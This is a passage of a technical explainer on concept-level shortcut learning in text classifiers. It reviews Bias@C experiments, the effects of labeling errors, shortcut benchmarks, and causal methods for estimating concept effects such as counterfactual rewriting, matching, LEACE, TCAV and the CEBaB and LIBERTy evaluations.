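| IMDB: comedy | Positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
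| IMDB: music | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Yelp: food | Positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Yelp: service | Negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Yelp: price | Positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| CeBaB: food | Positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| CeBaB: service | Positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| CeBaB: ambiance | Positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |

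For DistilBERT, 11 of the 12 scores moved in the expected direction, and their average size rose from 3.5 to 8.6. This is the study's best evidence that models learn concept shortcuts. The test reviews were the same before and after, so mixed or difficult reviews can't explain the change. The CeBaB results also don't depend on GPT-3.5's labels.

Llama 2's scores changed much less, from an average size of 3.6 to 4.8. But a small change in Bias@C doesn't mean the skew was harmless. For food in CeBaB, Llama 2's score rose by only 0.6 points, while its accuracy fell from 76% to 65% on reviews that mention food and from 74% to 62% on the rest. Removing reviews also shrinks the training set and changes its mix of ratings, which could lower accuracy even if the model learned no shortcut.

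The largest score in the study came from BoolQ, where DistilBERT's score rose from 5.21 to 50.63 when every training question about history had the answer "yes". However, the model's accuracy was only 55% to 57% on balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%. It had barely learned the task, so it had little besides the shortcut to base its predictions on.

Skewed prompts had smaller effects than skewed fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 saw eight examples, and in the skewed prompts the four that mentioned the concept all had one label and the other four had the opposite label. Compared with balanced prompts, the skewed prompts changed the 12 sentiment scores by an average of 1.6 points, while skewed fine-tuning had changed DistilBERT's by 6.9. The researchers suggest that a few examples are not enough to form a strong shortcut. GPT-3.5 also classified about 98% of Yelp reviews correctly with either kind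 of prompt, so a shortcut could have caused few errors on those reviews.

### Words for one concept have similar representations

The researchers also investigated why a model would learn a concept instead of a list of words. They took the words most associated with size, color and style in the shoe reviews, fed them to the fine-tuned DistilBERT, and grouped the resulting representations by similarity. Four small clusters appeared, each made up of words for a single concept.

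If the model represents "taupe" and "teal" similarly, a training review that links "taupe" to praise will also shift the output for "teal". This makes concept shortcuts plausible even for rare words. But the experiment covered only a few words, chosen because they were typical of their concepts. It also doesn't show that the model's ratings depend on what the words in a cluster have in common.

### Scores that don't follow the data

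Some results fit poorly with the idea that Bias@C tracks a shortcut learned from the data. DistilBERT's score for "music" fell from 12.07 to 8.25 after training on skewed data, although every remaining review that mentioned music was positive. In the original shoe data, reviews that mentioned size were more often negative, but the score for "size" was above zero. The same happened with "service" on Yelp. The sign of DistilBERT's original score matched the more common label for only six of the 12 sentiment concepts, although four of the six mismatched scores were within 1 point of zero.

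Chance could explain many of the small scores. Suppose 200 positive and 200 negative test reviews mention a concept, and the model gets 90% of each right. The uncertainty from these reviews alone gives Bias@C a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} = 0.03$$

or 3 points. The study gives no margins of error, so a score of 2.11 for "size" may mean nothing.

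Chance is a less likely explanation for "style", which had a high score in all three models. With balanced prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 11.58, almost the same as DistilBERT's 11.56 after fine-tuning on the shoe reviews. The researchers attribute bias that remains with balanced prompts to correlations already inside the model. The reviews could also be responsible, because the words most associated with "style" include "stylish" and "frumpy", which express an opinion as well as mention style. A reader who uses these words to judge a review is doing the task properly, so part of the score may not reflect a shortcut.

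### Masking ten words

The study's most important comparison tests whether a concept shortcut is just a shortcut based on a few words. For concepts with scores above 1, the researchers compared three changes to the training data: masking the ten words with the highest PMI for the concept, removing texts until the concept was balanced between the labels, and adding counterfactual texts to balance it.

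GPT-3.5 made the counterfactual texts by inserting the concept into texts that lacked it while keeping the sentiment the same. For example, it added the sentence "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices" to a complaint about a zoo's signs and exhibits.

The table gives the average size of Bias@C, ignoring its sign, calculated from the study's results for each concept.

| Training data | DistilBERT, 8 concepts | Llama 2, 10 concepts |
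|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 4.19 |
| Ten words masked | 4.41 | 2.98 |
| Texts removed | 3.39 | 3.91 |
| Counterfactual texts added | 2.74 | 2.90 |

(The study's text gives 3.43 for removing texts from DistilBERT's data, slightly more than its own table implies.)

For DistilBERT, masking the words helped little, while adding counterfactual texts nearly halved the average. The researchers conclude that the shortcut is not equivalent to a shortcut on a few tokens. This holds for the ten words they masked, but a longer or better list might have helped much more. PMI favors rare words, and the list for "size" includes "9m", "8w" and "7-75" but not "size" itself. The list for "color" includes "taupe" and "champagne" but not "black" or "brown". Masking such words leaves most mentions of the concept in place, especially if the concept is spread over many terms, like the 200 food terms in the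 earlier calculation.

Masking also raised some scores, an odd result that the averages obscure. DistilBERT's score rose from 1.38 to 5.94 for "color" and from 3.70 to 4.75 for "acting". Without "color", the average would have fallen from 5.40 to 4.19, a much larger improvement. The researchers also chose concepts with high original scores. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, so retraining alone would tend to lower them.

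For Llama 2, masking worked almost as well as adding counterfactual texts. For "music", masking halved the score from 5.35 to 2.68, while adding counterfactual texts raised it to 8.01. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that models learn a concept beyond its words. A more convincing test would use words for the concept that never appeared in training. If the model still treated those words as a cue, a list of training words couldn't explain its behavior.

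### Why concepts are hard to label

All these scores depend on knowing which texts mention the concept, and reasonable people can disagree about that. A review that praises a bar's happy hour might count as being about food, drink, price or all three. People can also disagree about whether a concept is irrelevant to the label. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that humor in film reviews may be a legitimate sign of a positive opinion, whereas the earlier study chose "comedy" as a concept that shouldn't affect sentiment.

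Concepts are harder to label when a review only implies them. The GPT-3.5 prompt specified concepts "explicitly mentioned" in the review, but in Hellwig and colleagues' German reviews, criticism of service was implicit much more often than praise of it. A labeler that counts only explicit mentions would therefore make more mistakes on negative reviews than on positive ones.

Concepts also tend to occur together. Many restaurant reviews discuss both food and service, so removing negative reviews about food also removes negative comments about service. A model's score for "food" may then rise partly because the model has learned to rely on service, which scoring each concept separately can't reveal.

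In a check on CeBaB, GPT-3.5's labels for "service" matched people's labels 90.4% of the time, close to the average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators. The check covers only one concept, and labels that are 90% accurate can still distort the results considerably.

### How labeling errors shrink a gap

Suppose a model gets a fraction $a$ of positive reviews right when they mention a concept and a fraction $b$ when they don't. The labeler flags some reviews as mentioning the concept. Let $q_1$ be the share of flagged reviews that really mention it, and $q_0$ the share of unflagged reviews that really don't. If the labeler's errors are unrelated to the model's, the measured gap is

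$$\big[q_1 a + (1-q_1)b\big] - \big[(1-q_0)a + q_0 b\big] = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(a-b)$$

The labeler in this table flags 90% of the reviews that mention the concept (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

| Among 1,000 positive reviews | Concept in half | Concept in a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mention it | 500 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 90 |
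| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 90 |
| $q_1$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $q_0$ | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Measured gap as a share of the true gap | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The labeler is equally good in both columns, but when the concept is rare, half of the flagged reviews don't mention it. A true gap of 12 points would be measured as 9.6 points for the common concept and 5.9 for the rare one. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives an equivalent formula for gaps between groups of people.

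Labeling errors can also produce a nonzero score when the true score is zero. Suppose mentioning a concept makes both positive and negative reviews 10 points easier to classify, so the true Bias@C is zero. If half of the positive reviews mention the concept but only a tenth of the negative ones do, using the labeler in the table would give gaps of 8.0 points for positive reviews and 4.9 for negative ones, and so a Bias@C of 3.1.

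A labeler that misses more implied mentions in negative reviews than in positive ones has a similar effect. In the German data, 12% of service mentions in positive reviews are implicit, compared with 36% in negative reviews. If a labeler missed all of these and made no other errors, and the concept occurred in half of each group of reviews, the positive gap would shrink to 89% of its size and the negative gap to 74%.

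If the labeler and the model tend to make mistakes on the same texts, the measured gap can even be too large. Awasthi and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted people's incomes and seven classifiers that guessed their gender. The true gap between men and women was 11.5 points. The gender classifiers were all 83% to 84% accurate, but the gaps measured with them ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, and the least accurate classifier gave the estimate closest to the true gap.

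A developer can label a small sample by hand, estimate the error rates and divide the measured gap by the factor above. In another test by Awasthi and colleagues, on soccer players' wages, this correction reduced the average error from 8.3 to 4.6 points with 250 correct labels. The two kinds of error were nearly unrelated in that test. The correction made the estimate worse on the income data, where they were related.

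Newer language models make fewer labeling errors, but the same problem applies. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring errors can bias later results even when the labels are more than 90% accurate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the bias can change with the language model that does the labeling. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines methods that combine human and machine labels to correct this bias. These methods reduce the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, but they don't control the risk of missing a real one, so a model could still rely on a concept shortcut even if a developer finds none this way.

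### Building shortcuts from words, style and concepts

Researchers can avoid labeling errors by adding the shortcut themselves. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark with seven shortcuts of three kinds, which they call occurrence, style and concept.

The occurrence shortcuts add text to Yelp reviews and to comments labeled with emotions. In the simplest version, the word "honestly" appears in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. A second version uses 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". In a third, each review begins with the place where the customer wrote it, which is a country for high ratings and a city for low ones.

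For the style shortcuts, Llama 2 70B rewrote texts in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The concept shortcuts use beer reviews, and the model must rate how the beer feels in the mouth. The *concept occurrence* version adds a passage about aroma to favorable reviews and a passage about appearance to unfavorable ones, whatever opinion the passage expresses. The *concept correlation* version adds aroma reviews with the same rating, so a model could rate the aroma instead.

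After fine-tuning, each model was tested on one set with the same pattern as the training data and another that broke this pattern. The table gives the fall in macro F1, a score out of 100 that weighs each class equally, from the first test set to the second. The first five rows use the emotion data and the last two use the beer reviews.

| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
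|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal or casual | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Concept occurrence | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Concept correlation | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The country and city shortcut comes close to providing the test that the masking experiment lacked, because its test set contained 46 countries and 40 cities that never appeared in training. BERT still lost 43 points, so it must have learned something more general than a list of names. It may not have learned the full concept of a country, since parts of names, such as "land", could also have helped.

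The Llama models hardly used this shortcut or the occurrence of a concept, but style shortcuts lowered their scores by more than 30 points. Style affects every sentence of a text, and the August 2026 study of feature strength also found that such features were strong. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge could change the correct label, particularly for lukewarm reviews. Style had less consistent effects in tests of misinformation detectors, where *Truth over Tricks* (2025) reports that style shortcuts lowered some scores and raised others, while sentiment shortcuts lowered nearly all of them.

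The losses depended heavily on how closely the shortcut matched the label. BERT's accuracy on the changed test fell by 21.7 points when every training review was paired with an aroma review with the same rating, but by only 5.6 points when the researchers deliberately matched the ratings 80% of the time. The larger losses in the benchmark therefore come from correlations stronger than those in most datasets.

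The benchmark also provides evidence that word-level scores understate a model's reliance on a shortcut when the shortcut appears in many different wordings. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to measure how much the added tokens pushed BERT toward a five-star rating.

| Shortcut in Yelp reviews | Average SHAP score | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 1.58 | 27 points |
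| Synonyms of "honestly" | 0.33 | 19 points |
| Country names | 0.19 | 27 points |

Country names did as much damage as "honestly" but scored only an eighth as high. Their score may have been lower partly because the shortcut also used city names. Even so, a developer who ranked tokens by score would have been much more likely to notice "honestly" than the country names.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three training methods meant to resist shortcuts, and none resisted all seven shortcuts. One method, which bases its prediction on selected whole sentences, almost completely ignored the sentence about a country or city. But its performance fell more than BERT's under both style shortcuts on Yelp, because every sentence carried the style.

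### Tests since 2025

Kocak and colleagues tested for concept shortcuts by training models on some concepts and testing them on others. They used GPT-4o to identify the main concept of each review, then trained models on reviews about the concepts most strongly linked to a label. RoBERTa scored 88.5% on IMDB and 93.8% on Yelp for new reviews about the same concepts, but 78.8% and 89.3% for reviews about concepts balanced between the labels.

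Shortcuts are probably not the only cause of these drops, because the two test sets cover different subjects and one may be harder. The concept labels are also uncertain. Seven people rated the accuracy of ten labels from each dataset, and gave more than 3 out of 5 every time for Yelp but only 70% of the time for IMDB. Labeling each review with only its main concept ignores everything else it mentions.

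In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relied on a concept by reversing the concept's correlation with ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on CeBaB reviews, where those that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the rest always had low ones. On reviews with the opposite pattern, the model was less accurate than one trained without the correlation. Each prompt listed the concepts in the review, which made the shortcut easier to learn, but the model could have relied on the word "ambiance" in the list instead of recognizing the concept in the review. A second experiment, with food as the shortcut, left out the list and so tested reliance on the concept itself.

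Associations from pretraining require a different test because researchers can't rebalance the data a model was already trained on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) took reasoning problems that fit common sense and swapped their events to create unlikely versions. On PrOntoQA, a logic dataset, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.25%. The gap was smaller on CLadder, a dataset about cause and effect, but the model's accuracy there was close to random guessing, so it had little room to fall.

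Matton and colleagues use two tasks in which the shortcut's value is known for every text. In one, a model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender, which the dataset records. In the other, the model grades solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers add a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct" to the end. Adding the sentence themselves removes the labeling errors, but they use only three fixed sentences, so a model could rely on the exact wording without responding to the same opinion expressed in another way.

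## Estimating how much a concept changes a prediction

Bias@C compares different reviews, so a score can reflect other differences between them as well as the concept. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore color, and recoloring a bar didn't change its prediction. But comparing green bars with red ones could still suggest that color matters. Suppose the classifier always correctly outputs 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, and the two are equally common. Its average output is then 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, a difference of 0.8 that comes entirely from orientation.

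### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the *causal concept effect* of a concept $C$ on a model $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

$do(C=1)$ means making the concept present while leaving everything else that shaped the input unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula would compare inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't. That comparison gave the misleading 0.8 for the bars, whereas the formula with the $do$ gives an effect of zero for color.

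For a single text $x$, the effect of changing the concept from $c$ to $c'$ is

$$\text{ICaCE}(x, c \to c') = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

where $x_{c \to c'}$ is the *counterfactual text*, the version that the same writer would have produced if only the concept had been different.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, give the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", with a rating of four stars. Changing the food from good to bad gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", with two stars. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the five ratings:

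| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 5% | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Counterfactual | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Effect | +20 | +45 | +5 | −50 | −20 |

The bottom row shows the single-text effect. The model's average rating falls by 1.75 stars, from 3.95 to 2.20, while readers lower theirs by 2 stars.

Which concepts should stay fixed depends on how they are related. A *confounder* influences both the concept and other parts of the text, so it has to stay the same. A *mediator* changes with the concept and then changes the text. If men and women tend to work in different hospital departments, a nurse's department is a mediator for gender. The *total effect* of gender includes any resulting change of department, while the *direct effect* holds the department fixed. Someone who suspects a gender shortcut usually wants the direct effect.

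### Rewriting the text or finding a match

Real reviews don't come with counterfactuals, so explanation methods have to approximate them, for example by having a language model write them. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, start with a graph of which concepts influence which. Their prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to keep fixed, and it can also list mediators that may change. They then run the model being explained on the original and the rewrite, and the difference between the two outputs estimates the concept's effect. Averaging over several rewrites makes the estimate more accurate.

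*Matching* uses an existing text instead. To estimate the effect of better service on the lobster review, a program could compare it with "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service", which praises the food and ambiance as the lobster review does, but also praises the service. Some versions of matching require the other concepts to have the same labels. Others represent each text as a list of numbers, as language models do internally, and pick the most similar text that has the desired value of the concept. Gat and colleagues trained a model to produce representations that place a review close to ChatGPT rewrites that changed the right concept and far from those that changed the wrong one.

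Matching can be 1,000 times faster than rewriting, but the two matched texts always differ in other ways. If the explained model responds differently to pizza and lobster, the estimated effect of service will include that difference.

### Erasing the concept from the activations

*Concept erasure* changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper proves that linear classifiers can't detect a concept exactly when the average activation is the same for texts with and without it. The method replaces each activation $x$ with

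$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average activation from $x$. $W$ then rescales the result so that the activations vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting this part from $x$ removes the concept. The model then continues from $r(x)$, and the change in its output is the estimated effect.

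Suppose a model represents each of the 1,000 restaurant reviews from the first example by two numbers. The first is 1 if the review mentions food and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is 1 if the customer was pleased and −1 if not. The two numbers agree in 90% of reviews, so their correlation is 0.8. LEACE's formula sets the first number to zero and subtracts 0.8 times its original value from the second.

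| Group | Reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, positive | 450 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Food, negative | 50 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) |
| No food, positive | 50 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| No food, negative | 450 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

The average is now zero for reviews with food and for reviews without it, as the theorem requires. But if a classifier's score is just the second number, food has no effect on it. Erasure still lowers that classifier's score for a typical happy review from 1 to 0.2, and would therefore wrongly attribute most of the score to food.

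Food has not really gone either. Among the positive reviews, those that mention food now have the value 0.2 and the others have 1.8, so anyone who knows the label can still tell them apart. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this dilemma is general. When a concept and a label are associated, hiding the concept from linear classifiers across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the concept detectable among examples that share a label. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photos of faces, the concept remained detectable in this way in all four image models. Their alternative equalizes the averages within each label separately. In the restaurant example, that would remove food and leave the second number unchanged, but fitting the method requires task labels as well as concept labels.

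### Concept vectors and Shapley scores

Activations can also provide a direction for the concept without any erasure. In *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), a researcher collects examples of a concept and some random examples, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer of the model. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the *concept vector* $v_C$. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure how the model's score $h_k$ for class $k$ would change if the activation $a(x)$ moved slightly in that direction:

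$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of examples in class $k$ for which $S_{C,k}$ is positive. Even a meaningless set of examples produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

The score counts only signs, so a concept that adds 0.01 points to every positive review scores 1.0, the same as one that adds 3 points. Correlations can also distort the score. In the experiment with colored bars, TCAV gave color the maximum score of 1.0 even though the network did not use color.

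In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) measure how well a set of concepts as a whole accounts for a model's predictions, which they call the set's *completeness*. Their method, ConceptSHAP, then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts.

A simplified calculation for the bars shows a weakness of this approach. Without any information, we could guess the classifier's output correctly 50% of the time. Knowing the color raises this to 90%, and knowing the orientation raises it to 100%. Color adds 40 points if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. Orientation adds 50 points if we learn it first and 10 if we learn it second, so its value is 30. Color therefore gets two fifths of the credit because it helps us predict the output, even though the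 classifier doesn't use it.

### Tests on human-edited reviews

To test such methods, researchers need to know the true effects. For the CEBaB dataset, Abraham and colleagues had people edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what they said about food, service, ambiance or noise. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts. Five people labeled each text's concepts and five rated it overall. The majority label matched the goal of the edit 99% of the time.

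The table shows how many stars a review gained, on average, when editors turned criticism into praise.

| Concept | Readers' ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but BERT responded to service about 45% more strongly than readers did. This could mean that BERT relies too much on service, although a rating should partly depend on it.

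The edits also allow a rough test for the food rule from the restaurant example. Adding praise of the food to a review that hadn't mentioned it raised BERT's rating by 0.82 stars, and adding criticism lowered it by 1.00. If BERT treated any mention of food as praise, the rise should be larger than the fall. It was smaller, though highly rated reviews leave less room for a rise.

The explanation methods did poorly on BERT. Abraham and colleagues compared six of them, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, with a simple form of matching that picks any review with the right concept labels. Only two of the six did as well as this baseline on any measure of error. However, the baseline used predicted labels for every concept and was given the change to estimate, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither advantage.

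Gat and colleagues then tested rewriting on the same dataset. Their error score treats the estimated and measured effects on each rating's probability as two vectors and averages three distances between them: the length of their difference, the difference between their lengths, and one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If a method estimated the effects on the lobster review as +10, +40, +10, −40 and −20 percentage points, the three distances from the effects in the earlier table would be 0.16, 0.12 and 0.01, and the error would be about 0.10.

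| Method | Average error over five models |
|---|---|
| Rewriting, small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT with examples | 0.30 |
| Matching, specially trained representations | 0.52 |
| Matching, same concept labels | 0.58 |
| Random review with the desired concept value | 0.66 |

Rewriting was clearly the most accurate method. When the researchers added the human-written counterfactuals to the texts available for matching, the error of their matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The method could find a good match when one was available, but there was seldom one among the ordinary reviews.

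### Texts generated from a causal model

Human editors can only guess what a reviewer would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by generating the texts from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each concept from other concepts and random noise. GPT-4o turns the concepts into text, using a template based on a real type of document and some invented personal details.

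The three datasets contain interviews with nurses, posts to a medical forum and personal statements from job applicants. The models being explained predict whether a nurse has experienced violence at work, which disease a patient has and how strong an applicant is. The texts average 310 to 350 words.

In the nursing data, the equation for the department is

$$D = \operatorname{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

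with $D$ limited to values from 0 to 3. $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a code for race, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Take an African American man, for whom $R$ is 0, and suppose the noise is 0.8. The sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To create the counterfactual, a program keeps the noise, changes the gender and recalculates. The sum is now 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. GPT-4o then writes a new interview with the same template and personal details. One of the published examples makes these same two changes.

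Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, three of them fine-tuned and two prompted (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). Besides the error score, they measured *order agreement*, which is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
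| Matching, predicted concepts | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general text representations | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure with LEACE, medical posts only | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE was scored only on the medical posts, because a symptom can be absent but "no gender" or "no age" isn't a meaningful change. Rewriting also did worst on these posts, with an error of 0.67 and an order agreement of 0.36, so erasure may not be worse than rewriting, although it looks worse in the table.

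The best method's lead also depended on the model it explained. The method used a fine-tuned DeBERTa model to find matches, and its error was 0.16 when explaining another fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, not much better than the 0.52 to 0.53 of several other matching methods. A developer explaining a large prompted model should therefore expect much less from the method than the average suggests.

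Developers often want a list of the most influential concepts. Toker and colleagues show the top three for one model on each dataset, and every method missed at least one of them on at least one dataset. Fine-tuned matching found the three most influential symptoms in the medical posts. But when GPT-4o judged job applicants, race was the third most influential concept, and both methods tested there missed it. Fine-tuned matching listed age instead and rewriting listed socioeconomic status, so a developer using either method to check for a racial shortcut would have got the wrong answer.

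The generated pairs can also test the models directly. GPT-4o's judgments of applicants changed less with race, gender and age than those of the fine-tuned models, which Toker and colleagues attribute to training against bias. But a nurse's race changed GPT-4o's predictions more than any other model's.

### Why rewriting won one test and lost the other

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB rewards methods for imitating human editors. People and language models both make small edits when asked to change what a short review says about the service. In LIBERTy, the reference text comes from equations that the rewriting model has never seen. The model might change "male" to "female" and leave the nurse in psychiatry, when under the equations she would move to intensive care. Matching has an advantage on LIBERTy because its candidate texts come from the same equations.

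Unchanged mediators can't be the whole explanation. On the job applications, Toker and colleagues compared a prompt that let mediators change with one that told the model to keep every other concept fixed. They call the first prompt the best, but the second did slightly better in their results, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order agreement of 0.58 against 0.54. If unchanged mediators were the main problem, the second prompt should have done worse.

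GPT-4o writes the counterfactual from scratch, so details unrelated to the concept can also change. In the published nursing example, the man is named James, while the dialogue labels the woman only "Nurse". If the model being explained responds to such differences, the effect that LIBERTy treats as correct will include their influence.

Gat and colleagues prove that counterfactual methods always rank concepts in the right order if the approximate counterfactuals have the same average prediction as the true ones. A language model's rewrites may not meet this condition, so an order agreement of 0.49 doesn't necessarily contradict the proof.

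LIBERTy also measures total effects. A test for a gender shortcut should show whether the prediction changes when gender changes but the department doesn't, so the rewrite that leaves the nurse in psychiatry is more useful here than LIBERTy's own counterfactual. Rewriting's low score is therefore a weak reason to avoid it when testing for shortcuts. A stronger reason for caution is that a rewrite can change other things unnoticed, so a developer should check a sample by hand.

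The methods might rank differently on real texts than on synthetic ones. Thirteen people checked a sample and found that the texts conveyed 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the job applications. Real writers may imply a concept in ways that GPT-4o doesn't, and a developer may not have hundreds of similar texts to match against.

### Measuring effects on generated answers

These methods subtract one set of probabilities from another, which doesn't work when a model writes a free-form answer. ConceptX, the method of Amara and colleagues, compares the meanings of answers instead. If $S$ is the set of content words kept in the prompt, its value is

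$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(f(S)),\, E(t)\big)$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's answer, $t$ is a target text and $E$ converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A word's score is the average value of prompts that keep the word minus the average value of prompts that don't. To keep the prompts grammatical, some versions replace words with neutral alternatives or antonyms instead of deleting them.

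The target is often the model's original answer, but it can also be a quality such as a sentiment, in which case the scores show which words in the prompt move the answer toward it. When Amara and colleagues used these scores to edit prompts, the sentiment of the answers shifted by 0.252, compared with 0.131 for random edits. This is good evidence that ConceptX finds influential words, though it scores them one at a time.

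### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether explanation methods can be trusted when several of them highlight the same concept. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often seem to correspond to concepts.

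The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from features in one layer of GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much each feature contributed to that network's predictions. To measure actual effects, they changed 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how each change affected its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

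The three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The methods also did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. Some of this mismatch may come from the design, because the scores explained the added network while the effects were measured on GPT-2's predictions, and the network and GPT-2 may use different features. The test also covers only one small, old model and one task. Even so, close agreement among the methods did not mean that their scores explained much about GPT-2.

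A second test used edits whose effect on sentiment was known. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. So a developer who deletes a mention of food and finds that no feature stands out can't conclude that the model ignored the mention.

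### Models built to expose concepts

An alternative to explaining a finished model is to train one whose predictions pass through named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label text with them. They then inserted a layer just before the model's output that represents its internal state as a sum of concept directions and a remainder. In simplified form, the score for the next token $y$ is

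$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

where $c_k$ is how active concept $k$ is, $e_k$ is its direction, $r$ is the remainder and $W_y$ is the output weights for the token. If "food" has an activation of 2 and $e_k \cdot W_y$ is 1.5, the concept adds exactly 3 points to the score. TCAV and LEACE have to estimate a concept's direction after training, but here the direction is part of the calculation that produces the output.

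The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments across model sizes, the performance lost by adding concepts didn't grow as models got larger, and larger models passed more of their predictions through the concepts. These results are some evidence against the claim that interpretable language models must perform poorly, though the models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones.

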